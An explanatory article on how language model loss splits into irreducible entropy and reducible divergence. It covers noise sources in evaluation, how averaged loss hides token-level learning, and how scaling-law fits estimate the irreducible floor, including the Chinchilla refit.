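# Separating irreducible noise from capability signal when evaluating language model training

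## What a language model's loss measures and why part of it cannot fall

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it on a large body of text, the corpus, by adjusting its internal numbers so that the actual next tokens get higher probabilities. They track its progress with the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

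Even a perfect predictor would have some loss on ordinary text, because what people have just written doesn't fully determine what they write next. A real model's loss is therefore the sum of this part, which no training could remove, and a part that better prediction could remove. Developers see only the total. The split matters most when people argue over whether an ability appeared suddenly during training, or whether a model has come close to a dangerous level of skill.

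### One sentence, token by token

Suppose a model gives the eight tokens of the sentence "The winner was Odile (France)." the made-up probabilities below. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the model's probability for that token given all the tokens before it. Because the logarithm is natural, the loss is in units called nats.

| Token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.303 |
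| winner | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| was | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Odile | 0.001 | 6.908 |
| ( | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| France | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| ) | 0.98 | 0.020 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The losses add up to 19.36 nats, or 2.42 nats per token on average. More than a third of the total comes from the name. Thousands of names would fit a stranger, so even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability over them. The closing bracket adds almost nothing, because an open bracket followed by a country nearly always closes there, and a closing quotation mark is often just as predictable. A fair coin is a simpler example of unavoidable loss, since there are two candidates after "the coin landed on" and nothing in the text favors either.

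Losses are also uneven in real models. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models that predict text one byte at a time (a byte is one letter in plain English text). The loss was near zero at many bytes, and the large losses were concentrated near the boundaries of the word-like chunks that the models had learned to form. That makes sense, since the next letter is easier to predict after "Franc" than after a space. But a large loss at a boundary could occur because the text has several plausible continuations or because the model hasn't learned enough to predict the next byte well.

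### Entropy plus divergence

The split between those two sources has an exact form. Fix one context, meaning the text in front of the token. Let p(y) be the true probability that token y comes next and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss is −Σ p(y) ln q(y), summed over all possible tokens. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) ln p(y) gives

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)].

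The first term on the right is the entropy of the next token, a measure of how open the choice is. It contains only p, so nothing about the model can change it. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the true distribution: the average extra loss that comes from using q where p was correct. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Averaging over contexts yields the identity in the form used by Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*:

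loss = entropy of the next token given the context + mean Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The entropy term is the irreducible loss, and the divergence term is the reducible loss. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) gave these names to the two parts of a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. To interpret the fitted parts as entropy and divergence, they had to assume that an infinitely large model with unlimited data could match the true distribution exactly.

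Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a model gives heads and tails 50% each. The model's loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats on every toss. This is the sum of the coin's entropy, −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611 nats, and the divergence, 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082 nats. A model that learned the coin's exact probabilities would cut its loss by only 12%. A model that overestimated the bias and gave heads 90% would do worse than the even split, with an expected loss of 0.765 nats.

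The identity holds on average but can be far off for a single toss. Even a perfect predictor of this coin has a loss of 0.357 nats on heads and 1.204 nats on tails, so a high loss on one token is weak evidence of anything.

A harder problem is that we cannot observe the true probabilities. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person asked who feared violence answers "the councilmen" without hesitation, so the entropy of the answer is zero. Language models from around 2016 split their probability roughly evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators. Their loss on this answer was therefore about ln 2, again 0.693 nats, and all of it was reducible.

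| What comes next | True probabilities | Model's probabilities | Loss | Irreducible | Reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss of a fair coin | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Toss of the biased coin | 70/30 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| Answer to Winograd's question | 100/0 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The model's output and its expected loss are the same in every row. Only the true probabilities differ, and the model's output doesn't include them. This is why Arora and Goyal conclude that computing the reducible part requires knowledge from outside the corpus about how people would continue the text.

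The irreducible part of the loss also depends on the context the model is given. If an earlier paragraph had listed Odile among five finalists with equal chances, the entropy of her name would have been ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how well trained models predict a token from the n tokens before it. They model the entropy as falling toward a limit as n grows, with the remaining gap proportional to n^(−γ). They found that γ was about 0.325 for a collection of simple machine-written stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. At these rates, doubling the context removes about a fifth of the gap for the stories and a sixth for the articles.

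A loss floor that looks permanent may partly reflect information missing from the prompt. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) divides the uncertainty a prompt leaves into two kinds. More context would remove the first kind, such as uncertainty about a fact stored in a database. The second kind concerns matters with no fixed answer, such as a reader's taste in fiction. A larger model with the same prompt can remove neither, but a search tool may supply the missing fact, and the loss would then fall below the irreducible loss for the shorter prompt.

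### Nats per token and bits per byte

The average loss depends on how the software that cuts text into tokens, the tokenizer, does its cutting. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, and they usually switch from natural logarithms to base 2, which turns nats into bits:

bits per byte = (nats per token) ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token).

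The sentence about Odile has 30 bytes and eight tokens, or 3.75 bytes per token, so its loss of 2.42 nats per token equals 0.93 bits per byte. A real example comes from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish texts from before 1918. Its 349-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.6726 nats per token on text that averaged 3.356 bytes per token, or 1.149 bits per byte.

The same project shows why the conversion is necessary. Its tokenizer produced tokens averaging 3.079 bytes with a vocabulary of 4,000 possible tokens, and 4.208 bytes with a vocabulary of 32,000. If two models, one for each vocabulary, both predicted the text at 1.149 bits per byte, their losses would be about 2.45 and 3.35 nats per token. The second model would look far worse only because each of its tokens covers more text. The irreducible loss per token shifts in the same way. Wang and colleagues point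 out that changing how a text is split into tokens doesn't change its total entropy, as long as the splitting is deterministic and reversible. Finer splitting spreads that entropy over more tokens, so the irreducible loss per token falls while the irreducible loss per byte stays the same.

Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and these effects don't cancel. On English web text, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. At 200,000, two tokenizers built by different methods gave scores 0.88 bits per byte apart. This happens because a tokenizer built from data turns common strings into single tokens, so even a model that has learned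 nothing favors common text.

A better score in bits per byte does not necessarily mean better answers, either. Among 85 trained models that differed mainly in their tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found only weak correlations between bits per byte and test scores. The strongest was −0.30, on a set of school math problems, and the correlation on a grammar test was +0.02. None of this undermines comparisons within one training run, because the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) share a tokenizer and rank the same in either unit on the same text.

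### Other things called noise

Irreducible loss is a constant offset on a fixed test text, so the common practice of calling it "noise" can cause confusion. Subtracting one checkpoint's expected loss from another's cancels the entropy and leaves the difference between their divergences. Researchers also use "noise" for several things that make measurements fluctuate or make them wrong.

Run-to-run noise is the difference between training runs that are identical except for the random seed or the order of the data. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model five times with different seeds, and the final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a larger figure, about 0.008 nats, for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens. A gap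 of 0.01 nats between two runs would be worth attention in the first setting but could easily be due to chance in the second.

Test scores can vary far more than the loss does when a training run is repeated. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) ran trillion-token training three times for each of two models. Each model's final losses differed by less than 0.07%. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the smaller model's lowest score was nearly 10% below its highest. With only three runs per model, the true spread may be wider.

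Sampling error comes from using a finite test set. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a model that gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Another equally good set of 100 questions would typically change that score by about five, so a score of 52 from another model does not show that the other model is better. Scores vary further when a model gives different answers to the same question. Sampling error usually matters less for the loss, because test texts are long. Ajroldi and colleagues used 204,800 sequences and put its contribution at 0.0006 nats, under a quarter of the effect of the seed. Even on a benchmark, sampling error can be smaller than other noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts it at ±3.4 percentage points for a test of 1,000 questions, and reports that variation between training runs was roughly twice as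 large.

Wrong answer labels in a benchmark can keep a model that answers every question correctly from getting a perfect score. *Jais 3* (2026) cites errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. Unlike irreducible loss, this kind of error can be removed by correcting the answer key. Similarly, more training runs average out the variation between random seeds, and a longer test reduces sampling error, but none of these remedies lowers the entropy of the next token.

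If the loss falls by 0.02 nats between two checkpoints, or a test score rises by two points, some of the change may be chance. A real fall in loss is a fall in reducible loss, but reducible loss covers everything a model can learn about text, including how often a particular website uses semicolons. Evaluators therefore still have to work out how much of either change reflects improved capability.

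## How an average over all tokens hides or exaggerates a gain

Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a particular ability, such as carrying a digit in a sum, and a model acquires that ability between two checkpoints. Its loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to 0.1, so the probability it gives to the correct token rises from under 1% to about 90%. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by

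(5 − 0.1) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0049 nats.

For a model with an average loss of 1.9 nats, that is a drop of about 0.26%.

Chance differences between training runs are often larger. The standard deviation across runs was 0.0027 nats for the models of Ajroldi and colleagues and 0.0082 for those in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. In the latter, changing only the initial weights or only the data order produced nearly as much variation as changing both. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares whole training curves of a 124-million-parameter model. Two runs differed by 0.011 nats on average when they had different initial weights, and by 0.016 when they had different data orders.

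The difference between two runs contains the noise of both, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single run. For the gain to reach two standard deviations of this difference, the ability would have to affect about one token in 640 at the lowest of these noise levels, and one in 210 at a single-run standard deviation of 0.0082. Seed noise matters less between two checkpoints of the same run, but the model also learns many other things between them, which makes a gain of 0.0049 nats hard to distinguish from the general decline in loss.

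### A small gap in the average, a large one underneath

An average can hide a mistake in the same way. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, could copy a string of zeros and a string of zeros that ends in a one. As the strings got longer, the probability of a correct copy collapsed for the string ending in a one. Yet the average losses on the two strings moved closer together, because the one badly predicted digit was averaged with more and more easy ones.

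Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, found an example in ordinary text. They compared models that use attention, the mechanism that lets a model look back at any earlier token, with designs that omit it and need less computation. They identified tokens that a model could predict by recalling something from earlier in the same text. If "Tim Rice" has already appeared, "Rice" is a good guess after the next "Tim". To exclude phrases the model might have memorized, they counted only word pairs that occurred at most 1,250 times in training. The table gives losses in nats for two models of about 360 million parameters, one with attention and one with a design called RWKV.

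| Tokens | Share of text | Attention | RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall tokens | 6.4% | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| All other tokens | 93.6% | 2.36 | 2.35 |
| Average | 100% | 2.25 | 2.28 |

The attention model and RWKV are nearly tied when averaged over all tokens, but they differ widely on recall tokens. There, the attention model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 50%, against 26% for RWKV. Across the attention-free designs in RWKV's family, recall accounted for 82% of the gap to attention on average. An attention model with 70 million parameters beat an attention-free model with 1.4 billion on recall tokens.

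### Gains that come from somewhere else

The average can also fall a lot when the ability of interest has not improved. Suppose 5% of a test text is boilerplate, such as license notices and website menus, and the loss on it drops from 0.5 nats to 0.1. The average falls by 0.02 nats, four times as much as in the opening example, even though the model is no better at arithmetic.

Memorized passages can also exaggerate a gain. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) compares models trained on a web corpus with and without repeated passages. The model that saw the repeats did better on test passages with near-copies in the training data, but about equally well on unique passages. A test set full of passages with near-copies would have made memorization look like general progress. On two test sets from other sources, the models trained without near-duplicates generally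 did best.

Loss can even rise while performance improves. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes ordinary language models that were trained repeatedly on a limited corpus until their loss on unseen text began to climb, while their scores on other tasks kept rising. A multiple-choice score depends on whether the correct answer has a lower loss than the alternatives, and the gap between the correct answer and the alternatives kept widening. A plausible but unconfirmed explanation is that the models became overconfident about tokens that mattered little for the tasks.

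### Discrete skills behind a smooth curve

If an average conceals individual gains, a smooth loss curve could consist of many sudden ones. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory. They suppose that prediction depends on indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a quantum or lacks it. The k-th most useful quantum matters for a fraction of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant. In the simplest version each token depends on a single quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the token's loss from b to a. A model that has learned the n most useful quanta then has an average loss of

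L(n) ≈ a + C × n^(−α),

where C depends only on a, b and α. Each quantum arrives as a step, but the steps become so small and numerous that the total follows a smooth power law. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the loss follows a power law in size too.

The theory works well on an artificial problem that Michaud and colleagues built to fit it. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. The loss on each subtask dropped abruptly after a plateau, while the average loss declined smoothly.

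"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports an exponent α of 0.083 across six models from the Pythia family. With that exponent, the paper's formula implies that fewer than 60 quanta would each matter for more than one token in 1,000, and that the thousandth quantum would matter for about one in 22,000. Learning the thousandth quantum would lower the average loss by only about 0.0002 nats, even if the loss on its tokens fell by the full 4.9 nats.

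Real tokens fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens whose loss dropped at one model size, but the loss on most fell at several sizes, as if they depended on several quanta. They also warned that the sharp drops might be noise, since they had only one training run per model size. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the theory to derive a scaling law for repeated data, on the argument that rereading a corpus adds no new examples of rare skills.

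### When each token is learned

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for steps in the losses of single tokens at a much larger scale. They carried out more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training text. They followed the same test tokens, each in its own context, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss:

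loss(a) ≈ ℓ + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The table explains the symbols, with made-up values for the token in the opening example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Position along the axis: training step, amount of data or model size | Training step |
| τ | Learning time, the point where half of the drop has happened | Step 20,000 |
| λ | Sharpness of the drop | 0.002 per step |
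| Δ | Total size of the drop | 4.9 nats |
| ℓ | Loss after the drop | 0.1 nats |

With these values, the loss is about 4.4 nats at step 19,000, 2.55 at step 20,000 and 0.7 at step 21,000. The middle 80% of the drop takes about 2,200 steps. Before and after the drop, the token contributes almost nothing to changes in the average.

The next step was to rebuild the aggregate curve from these pieces. The rate at which one token's loss falls forms a bell-shaped pulse centered on τ. Wang, Yang and colleagues grouped tokens by learning time, lined up the pulses and found that their average shapes were very similar. They then replaced every token's pulse with one shared shape, g, and kept only the distribution of learning times, p(τ), which they call the learning-time spectrum. The average loss should then fall at the rate

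−L′(a) ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ.

In words, the average falls fastest where the most tokens are being learned. The measured spectrum roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and ever fewer later on, and the reconstruction closely matched the actual rate of decline. The match held along three axes:

- **Training steps:** one 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on 300 billion tokens.
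- **Data:** 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model, on 1 to 35 billion tokens.
- **Model size:** 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens.

In further tests on a 19-million-parameter model, with several data mixtures and two tokenizers, the reconstruction explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate.

An experiment with artificial arithmetic problems supports the idea that the distribution of difficulty in the training data shapes the average loss curve. When the data contained equal numbers of problems at ten levels of difficulty, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. The model still learned the easy problems first and the hard ones last.

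This is good evidence that tokens improve at very different times. It is weaker evidence that each token improves in a single step, because the formula allows for only one main transition, so a token that improved in three stages would still get one learning time. However, for the tokens that Wang, Yang and colleagues show from three runs with different seeds, the loss dropped at similar times in each run. That makes it harder to dismiss sharp drops as noise, which Michaud and colleagues had feared might be necessary.

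Models tended to learn general web text, books and papers first, and reasoning and code later. They also learned tokens that required a long context later than those predictable from a few preceding words. Models may therefore gain the abilities that evaluators care about most while the average over all tokens is barely changing.

### Tokens that never improve

Some tokens, which Wang, Yang and colleagues call "unlearned", stay on their high plateau until training ends. These tokens add a constant amount to the average loss and don't contribute to its decline. The fitted curve can't show whether that constant is irreducible or comes from a pattern the model has yet to learn, because the curve describes only what happened during the run.

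In the arithmetic experiment, every problem had one correct answer out of 23 possible answers, so the irreducible loss was zero. A model that guesses evenly among the 23 has a loss of ln 23, or 3.14 nats, all of it reducible. Even so, some problems remained unlearned after 400,000 training steps.

To find out whether these problems were contributing anything, the researchers resumed training from earlier checkpoints for 10,000 steps. They replaced the answers to unlearned problems, amounting to 5% of the data, with random wrong ones. The loss on test problems hardly changed. At that stage, correct answers to hard problems helped the model no more than random ones. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't prove that the remaining loss is irreducible noise. The loss after a drop isn't an estimate of irreducible loss either, since the token might improve again with more training.

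### Gains and losses that cancel

An average can also stand nearly still because some tokens get worse while others get better. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured this in models of 14 to 472 million parameters. They defined interference as

D = 1 − |sum of all changes in token loss| ÷ (sum of the sizes of those changes).

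D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if gains and losses cancel exactly. Early in training, around the point where the loss curve suddenly flattens, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. The typical token's loss was still changing by about 0.5 nats with each doubling of training steps, but the average changed by only 0.025 nats. At D = 0.95, increases in loss made up 47.5% of the total change across tokens.

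That result is slightly at odds with the idea that tokens stay on plateaus. Real token curves are noisy, and a fitted S-curve smooths out much of the movement. The two findings can both hold if tokens fluctuate around their plateaus more than the formula suggests.

Michaelov and Arnett (2025) show what such a cancellation can look like in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, a study of grammar. They tested whether models prefer the correct verb in sentences such as "The athletes near the bike know", which are difficult because the noun closest to the verb may differ in number from the subject. They used models from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), trained with ten different seeds at each of five sizes.

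Consider three simple rules a model might follow for "is" and "are":

| Start of sentence | Always "is" | Match the nearest noun | Match the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete | right | right | right |
| The athletes | wrong | right | right |
| The athlete near the bike | right | right | right |
| The athlete near the bikes | right | wrong | right |
| The athletes near the bike | wrong | wrong | right |
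| The athletes near the bikes | wrong | right | right |
| Score | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

If a model moved from the first rule to the second, its average would rise from 50% to 67%, but its accuracy on "The athlete near the bikes" would fall from 100% to 0%.

The real models showed a similar but less clean pattern. At first they almost always preferred "is", which is about 2.5 times as common as "are" in their training data. Between roughly steps 128 and 512, their accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects, except where a singular noun came just before the verb, and fell sharply on singular subjects followed by a plural noun. Accuracy later improved on all sentence types. The average improved little until steps 256 to 512 and then rose, which hid the sharp fall on singular subjects followed by a plural noun. Michaelov and Arnett call their study exploratory, and it covers only one English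 construction in models of up to 410 million parameters. But the pattern also appeared with other verbs, where the models at first preferred the plural form because it was more common.

### Splitting the loss by direction

The grammar study depended on knowing in advance which sentences to separate. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for groups without choosing them beforehand. They first tracked each token's loss separately and grouped tokens whose losses changed at similar times. This can fail when a token depends on several skills, because its loss combines their effects.

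They therefore split each token's loss a second time, by direction in parameter space. A model's parameters are a long list of numbers, and every training step moves the model some distance through the space of possible lists. For a small step, the change in a token's loss is approximately

the sum over directions of (slope of the token's loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction).

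The POLCA method uses this formula with a small correction for curvature. At successive checkpoints, it finds the direction in which the loss surface curves most sharply, excluding directions it has already found. It then keeps a running total of each token's changes along each direction during training, and groups tokens whose totals for a given direction follow similar paths.

The clearest test used a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by ordinary loss largely recovered each digit's position in the answer, but not whether the digit required a carry. In the best group, 51.4% of the tokens involved a carry, hardly more than the 45% to 50% expected from random digits. With POLCA, the best group reached 97.3%. After the ordinary loss curve had flattened, 35.5% of POLCA's groups showed a sudden change, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss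 did.

The researchers then trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" followed the first clause of a sentence. These results are harder to judge because there were no known correct answers to compare them with and the researchers refined the labels by hand.

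Not every direction corresponds to a skill. When Kangaslahti and colleagues used random directions in the addition test, the best group still contained 90.2% carries, although only 3.1% of the groups had late sudden changes. A jump along one direction also doesn't necessarily mean that the model's abilities changed suddenly. The ordinary losses of the same tokens often remained smooth, because movement in other directions offset or blurred the change. Both models were tiny by current standards, and the method needs frequent checkpoints and heavy computation, so it is unclear how much of this applies to large models.

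### From a learned token to a useful ability

Step-like curves show that an average hides when learning happens, but they don't establish that each step adds a useful ability. In the data of Wang, Yang and colleagues, the median drop in loss was only 0.815. If this is in nats, a typical "learned" token became about 2.3 times as probable, for example going from 10% to 23%.

Even a large drop in loss may not be enough for a model to answer reliably. A loss of 0.1 nats is low for one token, but a model with that loss on each of 20 tokens in an answer would produce the whole answer only about 14% of the time. A model may also learn to predict a token for the wrong reason. If it matches verbs to the nearest noun, it gets "are" right in "The athletes near the bikes are" without having learned that verbs agree with their subjects.

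Loss can start to fall before a test can detect the related ability. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. During one steep fall in its loss, parts of the network began to focus on grammatically related words. Scores on a grammar test rose sharply only later in the same fall. When the researchers penalized this focus during training, the jump in grammar scores never came. So the early part of the fall reflected something the later ability depended on, but a test at that point would not yet have found the ability.

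The average can still track broad performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots results on two groups of benchmarks against bits per byte on unseen text. For each group, models of different sizes, trained in different ways, all fell on a single curve. But each point combines several tasks, so the result mostly shows that one broad average predicts another. The average may not predict a narrower ability. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), training loss had little correlation with how well models handled long documents, even when the loss came from training on long texts.

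Benchmark scores vary more than the loss when a training run is repeated, so they cannot simply replace it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on most benchmarks varied widely, even between runs that differed only in their initial weights.

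## Estimating irreducible loss from scaling curves

A single training run can't show how much of the remaining loss a far better model could remove, but many runs together might. If the loss falls along a regular curve as models grow, researchers can extend the curve to a model with unlimited size and data. The loss that the curve approaches is then an estimate of the irreducible loss. The usual procedure has four steps:

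1. Train a ladder of models that differ in the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, and record each model's final loss.
2. Fit the scaling law L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the results.
3. Read off E.
4. Compare the law's predictions with the losses of larger models that were not part of the fit.

The term A/N^α is the extra loss from a model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Both shrink toward zero as N and D grow, so the total loss approaches E, the fitted floor. The last step checks predictions of the total loss only at sizes that are practical to train. It can't check E directly, because no real run has unlimited N and D. An independent check has to come from the text itself, for example by having people guess the next letter or by running compression programs on it.

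### Choosing the best curve

The law has five unknowns: E, A, α, B and β. To judge a set of values, researchers take the logarithm of each predicted loss and subtract the logarithm of the observed loss. The difference, r, is roughly the relative error. They then add up a penalty over all runs, usually the Huber penalty:

Huber(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise.

With the common choice of δ = 0.001, the penalty is quadratic for errors up to about 0.1% and linear beyond that. A 10% error therefore counts about 200 times as much as a 0.1% error. With squared errors it would count 10,000 times as much, and a few badly trained models could distort the whole curve.

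No formula gives the best values directly, so an optimizer starts from a guess and adjusts the five values step by step to lower the penalty, until small steps no longer help. It may stop at values that are better than any nearby but worse than some distant combination. The standard precaution is to run the optimizer from every point in a grid of guesses and keep the best result. A widely used grid has five values each for α, β and ln E, and six each for ln A and ln B, which makes 4,500 starting points.

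### The Chinchilla floor

This method became popular through *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. People usually call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained next. The formula's fitted irreducible loss was 1.69 nats per token.

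In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce that fit. They had no table of results, so they reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper. Each point's position gave the model's size and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, roughly 6 × N × D), and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five outliers and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240 runs.

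| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

Refitting the law to thousands of random resamples of the runs gives an estimated standard error of 0.03 for the new floor. The original floor is about four standard errors below it.

The cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the penalty over runs instead of summing it. Averaging doesn't change which values are best, but it makes every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the optimizer stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained the suspiciously narrow interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision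 would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The published law also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The rounding made the law fit the runs much worse, but it did not contribute to the gap between the two floors.

Suppose a model evaluated on the same text has a loss of 1.95 nats per token. Its reducible loss is 0.26 nats if the floor is 1.69, but only 0.13 nats if the floor is 1.82. If the next checkpoint has a loss of 1.93, training has removed about 8% of the reducible loss with the first floor and 15% with the second. The corrected floor of 1.82 is also uncertain. Moving it by two standard errors in either direction gives the first checkpoint a reducible loss as low as 0.07 nats or as high as 0.19.

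The two fits disagree far less about total loss. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, much larger than any in the ladder, the original values predict a loss of 1.92 nats and the corrected values predict 1.97, a difference of under 3%. Their predictions of reducible loss, 0.23 and 0.16 nats, differ by 45%.

### Why many floors fit the same runs

Fixing the optimizer doesn't settle the matter, because different floors can fit the same runs almost equally well. Consider two made-up curves, where x is training compute relative to the smallest run in a ladder:

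- Curve 1: L = 1.500 + 1.500/x^0.10
- Curve 2: L = 1.696 + 1.304/x^0.12

| Compute (x) | Curve 1 | Curve 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10 | 2.691 | 2.685 |
| 100 | 2.446 | 2.446 |
| 10,000 | 2.097 | 2.128 |
| Unlimited | 1.500 | 1.696 |

If the largest run in the ladder is at x = 100, the curves differ by at most about 0.006 nats over the observed range, a gap that chance differences between training runs can produce. Yet their floors differ by almost 0.2 nats. A slow decline toward a low floor looks much like a faster decline toward a higher one, and the two separate clearly only at scales far beyond the ladder.

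In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for such alternatives in four real ladders, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and one from Meta's Llama 3 models. They fitted the five-parameter law to each ladder from 3,125 starting points. Then they searched for other parameter values that fitted the runs at least as well, and kept those that predicted the highest and lowest losses at 300 times the ladder's largest compute. Depending on the ladder, the compute these fits implied for reaching the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

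These factors would look smaller as differences in loss, because the curves are so flat at large scale that a small gap in loss corresponds to a large gap in compute. The study measured the spread in forecasts, not in estimates of E. But an estimate of E is the same kind of forecast extended to infinite scale, so there is little reason to expect it to be more certain.

Part of the spread came from imperfect optimization. The standard fits had penalties 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. However, even near-perfect optimization can leave a lot of ambiguity. In an artificial ladder of ten runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits, both with penalties within 1% of the lowest possible, that implied a 75-fold difference in compute. They designed this ladder to be ambiguous, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

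### What happens without the constant

Some studies have left the constant E out of the formula, which amounts to assuming that the irreducible loss is zero. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) tested the effect on six Pythia models. Leaving out E nearly halved the exponent for model size and made the mean squared error of the fit almost ten times as large.

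Leaving the constant out of a power-law fit makes the exponent too low when the loss has a floor. Without the constant, a power law is a straight line on log-log axes, while real loss curves flatten as they approach the floor, so the fitted line has a shallower slope. In the made-up example, a power law with no constant through the points at x = 1 and x = 100 has an exponent of 0.044, although the two curves have exponents of 0.10 and 0.12. Michaud and colleagues also left out the constant when they estimated the exponent of 0.083 for Pythia that they used in their theory of discrete skills, so that exponent is probably too low.

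Subtracting E first and then fitting a straight line to the remainder doesn't help much, because the fit still depends on an accurate value of E. Errors in E affect the remainder most for the largest models, which matter most for extrapolation.

### How the formula moves the floor

So far, every fit has used a sum of separate terms for size and data. That sum implies that doubling the training data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated how the loss changes across Farseer, a public grid of 404 training runs, and found that larger models gained more from extra data. They therefore added an exponent, k, to connect the two terms:

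L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. The researchers trained a new grid of runs and found that the best value of k was about 0.31. For three runs with both more parameters and more data than the rest of the grid, the new formula reduced the average prediction error from 5.17% to 0.70%.

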